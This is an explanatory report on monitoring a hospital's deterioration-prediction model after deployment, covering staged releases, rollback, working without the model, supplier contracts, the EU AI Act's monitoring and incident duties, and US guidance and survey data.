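Next, the hospital uses the new version for a small share of patients, say one in ten. This stage can reveal problems that a silent run cannot, such as alarms that reach the wrong nurse or that nurses ignore. Choosing the patients at random gives the fairest comparison, but nurses would have to work with two versions at once. Choosing whole wards avoids this, though the wards may differ in other ways.

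The hospital writes down a stopping rule before this stage begins, because managers who have spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away bad results. For example, it could return to the old version if the new one misses at least 16 of the first 50 true cases. If the new version's true miss rate is 20%, this rule has about a 3% chance of stopping the release by mistake. The chance of stopping it rises to about 43% if the miss rate is 30%, and about 90% if it is 40%. The rule therefore guards against large failures, but the hospital has to use the silent run to find smaller ones. The 50 cases take about a month to collect and their labels take two more weeks, so the hospital should wait for both before extending the new version to half of the patients and then to all of them.

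A slow release limits how often the hospital can retrain. In one of Dasari's simulations, retraining was scheduled every 500 cases but took 520 cases to complete, so every second scheduled retraining was missed.

Finally, staff record the alarm, the cause, the remedy, the test results and who approved the release. They also save a new baseline, because charts that still use the old one may raise alarms about changes the hospital made on purpose.

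### Why rollback can fail

Rollback is the quickest remedy for a bad update, and the staged release depends on it. But rolling back only helps if the update caused the decline. If a new treatment has changed how patients deteriorate, for example, the old version will be wrong about that too.

The old version may also no longer work with the hospital's data. Suppose the hospital installs a new version in March that reads the laboratory's new test codes, and the laboratory stops using the old codes in April. In June the new version is found to miss more patients, so staff restore the old one. It finds no results under the old codes, so it fills in averages, and sensitivity may fall further. If the model is rented, the supplier may have retired the earlier version.

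To keep rollback possible, the hospital saves the old model together with its cutoff, its settings and the software that prepares its data. For a few months after an update, staff run the old version silently on current patients and check its scores. They also practise switching back and time it, because the hospital should know how long a rollback takes before patients depend on one. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return to the previous version of GPT-4o in 2025.

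### Working without the system

Sometimes the safest response is to switch the model off. Guan and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model in April 2020, after changes in its patients led to false alerts. The invented hospital should withdraw its model if no tested remedy restores sensitivity to 75% and specificity to 88%.

Withdrawing a model can also lead to deaths if staff catch fewer deteriorating patients without it. Suppose that before the hospital bought the model, nurses and doctors caught 300 of the 500 patients who deteriorated each month, and that the declining model still catches 350. Switching it off might mean missing 50 more patients a month. The hospital could keep the model temporarily, with extra checks by nurses, if a named manager approves the exception and sets an end date. But if staff caught 375 without the model, the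 hospital would have no reason to keep it.

While the model is off, nurses measure every new patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure at fixed times and call a doctor when the readings pass written limits. If each check takes five minutes, checking each of the 333 patients admitted daily once takes about 28 nursing hours a day. With the model on, nurses make about 45 visits a day in response to alarms. The hospital therefore needs a list of extra staff and of work it can postpone.

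Staff lose the ability to screen patients without the model if they never practise it. After three years, many nurses will have joined the hospital since the model arrived and will never have screened patients without it. The hospital could hide the alarms on one ward for one shift every three months, while a supervisor watches the model's scores and steps in if nurses overlook a high-risk patient. Each exercise would show how long the checks take and which patients the nurses miss, giving the hospital recent figures to compare with the model's when deciding whether to switch the model off.

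## Assigning the work and meeting legal duties

As long as the hypothetical hospital uses its model, someone has to label records, read the charts, respond to the alarms and schedule the exercises run without the model. This work easily lapses because it has no end date and no single party has all the access and information the work requires.

### Why monitoring lapses

Suppose the hospital bought the model from a small company, which also retrains it. A data analyst at the hospital ran the acceptance test, chose the cutoff and set up the chart of misses. A year later she moves to another project, and the chart's alarms go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The hospital budgeted for installing the model but not for looking after it.

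The company cannot simply take over, because although it knows how the model works, it never learns which patients deteriorated. The hospital has those outcomes but cannot inspect the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST that draws on 87 papers and three workshops with outside experts and federal agencies, describes the same division in AI generally. It cites research which found that developers, hosting companies and providers each have only part of the information, and that a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless its customers find out and tell it.

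Workshop participants also said that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them, and that companies gain little from reporting their own incidents. Some participants could not find qualified staff, and one said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found something odd. The report quotes participants anonymously and does not count how many had each problem, so it is useful as a list of causes but does not show which are most common.

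Most large organisations have assigned responsibility for AI in general. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 5% had no department with primary responsibility for AI governance in 2025, down from 9% a year earlier. Information security had primary responsibility in 21% of organisations and risk or compliance in 19%. But a security department that writes AI policy for a whole company will not notice that one model is missing more patients. The invented hospital needs a named person to look after this model, with paid hours for the work and the authority to switch it off, and a deputy who can take over if that person leaves.

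### Who can see and do what

| | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the training data and the changes in each version | Yes | Only what the supplier discloses |
| Sees patients' records and scores | Only if the hospital sends them | Yes |
| Learns which patients deteriorated | Only if the hospital sends the labels | Yes, after some days |
| Hears about faults at other hospitals | Yes, if they report them | Rarely |
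| Can retrain the model | Yes | No |
| Can add checks by nurses or stop using the model | No | Yes |

Neither party can do the whole job alone, so the contract has to give each of them what it lacks.

The hospital first needs notice of changes. A silent run of a new version takes a month, and the last labels arrive two weeks later, so 60 days' notice would leave about two weeks to discuss the results. The notice should cover changes to settings and surrounding software as well as new models, since none of Anthropic's six faults in 2025 and 2026 involved a new version. A supplier will reasonably want an exception for urgent security repairs, which the hospital can accept if the supplier reports each repair the same day.

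The hospital also needs access to the old version. The silent run takes one month, the stage with one patient in ten takes another, and each is followed by a two-week wait for labels, which makes about three months in total. If the supplier retired the old version sooner, the hospital would have to finish its staged release unable to switch back. Six months' access would leave some time for problems that appear later.

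Third, each log entry should record the time, the model version, the inputs and the score the model returned. The hospital should keep its own copy of the logs, because it may need them in a dispute with the supplier.

The supplier needs outcome data, and the hospital benefits from providing it. If the hospital reviews 2,180 random admissions a month, it takes almost five months to detect the fall in sensitivity from 55% to 43% among patients who speak little of its language. Five similar hospitals that pooled their results would collect enough cases in a month. Pooling helps detect only faults that the hospitals share, since one hospital's broken data feed would barely change the combined figure. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, so the hospital could instead send monthly counts of caught and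 missed patients for each group. Counts are enough to detect a decline, though the supplier would need individual records to explain it.

Finally, the contract should let the hospital suspend the model and the payments when performance falls outside the agreed limits. If the hospital has to pay for three years regardless of performance, a manager who sees sensitivity fall below 75% has a reason to wait for another month of data before suspending the model. The two sides have to agree in advance how to measure performance, or disputes about labels will delay a decision that affects patients.

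A hospital may be able to negotiate all this with a small company, but a large supplier of language models will usually offer its standard terms. The hospital then has to protect itself in other ways, such as running its own regular tests or running an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these duties legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices and some systems used in hiring and lending. The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider generally develops the technology or has someone develop it, and a deployer uses it, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

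| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Design the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life cycle |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it presents a risk |
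| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died |

Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This gives the hospital a figure to check, although the article sets no minimum accuracy. Article 72 lets providers collect data from deployers, but the Act does not explicitly require the hospital to label a sample of patients and send the results, so a contract still needs to require this.

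The reporting duty in Article 73 works best for a sudden, visible failure. The 15-day deadline starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an organisation that doesn't measure its system's performance may never learn of anything to report. It is also hard to establish cause. When the invented model's misses rise from 100 to 150 a month, nobody can say which 50 patients the earlier model would have caught. Rao and colleagues cite a similar question about how incident reports can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. For AI in medical devices, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

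#### How a user becomes a provider

A hospital can take on the provider's much heavier duties without developing anything. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The invented hospital rents a general-purpose language model to search nurses' notes for signs of confusion. If that purpose counts as high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider of a system whose inner workings it cannot see. Retraining a bought model could also make the hospital the provider if it counts as a substantial modification. The hospital should settle whether it does before retraining, since a provider has to assess, document and register the system.

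#### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the duties in Articles 15 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

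The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear, because they are in a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the delayed part, so it is doubtful whether the monitoring duties have any practical effect before that part applies. A supplier should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

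The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This is convenient for suppliers but deals poorly with drift, because an unchanged model can get worse when its patients change. If retraining counts as a significant change, the exemption would also give suppliers a reason not to update an outdated model.

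Practical help for providers is still incomplete. The original Act required the European Commission to produce a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus dropped this requirement so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. It instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. In May 2026, most of the technical standards that would help providers show compliance were still being prepared.

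Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published guides to monitoring plans and incident reports. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* reports that the monitoring guide recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts, regular accuracy tests, training for the people who supervise the system, and a contingency plan. An organisation that wants to start before the Commission's guidance appears could use these guides.

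### Rules and guidance in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and since 2022 the law has let it approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, how it will test the result and what the risks are. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. For example, the company that supplies the invented hospital could get approval to retrain its model once a year, provided each new version has a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 88%.

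Such a plan removes a reason to leave an outdated model unchanged, but it covers changes the manufacturer makes and does not by itself detect changes in patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but this request created no new duties.

Banks have had detailed advice for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They asked banks to monitor models in use, compare their outputs with actual outcomes and have people independent of the developers challenge them. The guidance also covered purchased models, and the regulators asked banks to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable. Such guidance is not law, but banks have a strong reason to follow it because supervisors examine them regularly.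 Hospitals seldom face similar checks on the error rates of the prediction models they buy.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which applies to any sector, also recommends monitoring systems after release and clearly assigning responsibility for that work. The framework is voluntary, but 33% of respondents to a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey said it influenced their work on responsible AI. The 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, which sets no requirements, sorts monitoring into six kinds: functions, infrastructure, users, security, legal compliance and wider effects. It also records that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

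| Text | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | Binding, but with an unclear start for some systems |
| EU medical device law | Manufacturers | Already binding |
| FDA-approved plan for changes | Manufacturers that choose to submit one | Optional, but changes outside the plan may need a new application |
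| Bank guidance of 2011 | US banks | Guidance that supervisors can raise in examinations |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Voluntary |

### How many organisations monitor

Dolin and colleagues say that 9% of FDA-registered tools have a surveillance plan. This figure apparently comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which examined 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023 and found that 9.0% of the approval documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release.

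This finding is narrower than how it is usually stated. The 9% figure is good evidence that the public can rarely find out how a manufacturer will follow up its device, but it does not show that the other 91% go unmonitored. A manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning a study in the approval documents, and a hospital may monitor it whatever the manufacturer does. A promised study may also never take place.

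*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% reported evaluating them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. The 61% could include hospitals that tested their model only once, at installation, so the survey does not show how many kept measuring accuracy. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that had built their own models were more likely to have done these evaluations.

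Published research does little to fill the gap. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 sources, of which 100 were academic works and 36 came from elsewhere, such as company blogs and white papers. These sources show which methods people write about, and organisations that do no monitoring have little to publish. The reviewers found that this literature often overlooks practitioners' difficulties and that automated tools which users can adapt are scarce. This is consistent with Reuel and colleagues' finding that companies had about a third of the listed safeguards in full operation, but nobody seems to have a reliable count of organisations that regularly compare a model's output with correct answers.

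### What the incident figures show

Organisations have become less satisfied with how they handle AI incidents. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, and the share that rated it "good" fell from 39% to 24%.

Only 8% of organisations reported any incident in each year, or roughly 60 of the more than 750 respondents in the first round and 40 of the roughly 500 in the second. Stanford HAI does not state whether only these organisations rated their response, but the 2025 percentages would fit a group of 38, seven of which chose "excellent". In groups this small, chance would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in four. The combined share for "excellent" and "good" fell from 67% to 42%, which chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Some real loss of confidence is likely, although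 a different mix of organisations in the second round could also explain the fall.

The lower ratings do not necessarily mean that organisations have become worse at responding. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and a team that deals with several incidents a year may judge itself more strictly than a team that has dealt with only one.

The 8% is probably too low, because an organisation can report only the incidents it notices. If the invented hospital's model missed 50 more patients a month, that would count as an incident, because the survey's definition includes indirect harm to health from an AI system. But if nobody compared the model's scores with the outcomes, the hospital would truthfully answer that it knew of no incident. If it then began to monitor the model, its incident count would rise even though its patients were safer.

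Public records have a similar gap. The AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases from journalists and other sources, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI warns that the database favours English-language media and highly visible events. Newspapers are unlikely to report a slow rise in missed patients at one hospital, so the database would probably not record it.

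### The dispute over burden

Small organisations have a strong argument that monitoring is a greater burden for them. The number of records a hospital must review depends on the size of the decline it wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the hospital. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the invented hospital reviews 2,180 admissions, which takes a doctor about 363 hours. A hospital with a tenth of the patients has to review just as many. If both run this check once a quarter, it takes about 44 seconds of a doctor's time per admission at the large hospital and more than seven minutes at the small one, averaged over all admissions.

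The European Union gives similar reasons for the Omnibus. Late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and most EU companies are small. The Omnibus therefore lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had offered only to the smallest. Procedures can even prevent monitoring. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve a field study that needs no ethical review.

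Compliance costs have to be weighed against patient harm that nobody has measured. A patient at the small hospital faces the same risk from a declining model as a patient at the large one. Compliance costs appear in invoices and staff hours, and companies describe them to legislators, but patients whom a model missed do not know it and so cannot complain. If the model's sensitivity at the large hospital fell to 70% and stayed there unnoticed for a year, it would miss 600 more patients than before. No one knows how many real hospitals are in this position, and the absence of complaints is weak evidence that there are few.

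Small hospitals have a stronger case for relief from paperwork than from measurement. A small hospital can leave the statistics to a supplier that pools results from many customers. But it still has to keep the logs, record changes in its wards and laboratory, and find out what happened to a sample of its patients, because nobody else can. A doctor who spends two or three hours a week on this could review about 60 records a month, so 40 such hospitals could together supply more than the 2,180 records that one check needs. A hospital that cannot spare this time has no sound way to tell whether the model still works for its patients, and it would do better not to buy one.
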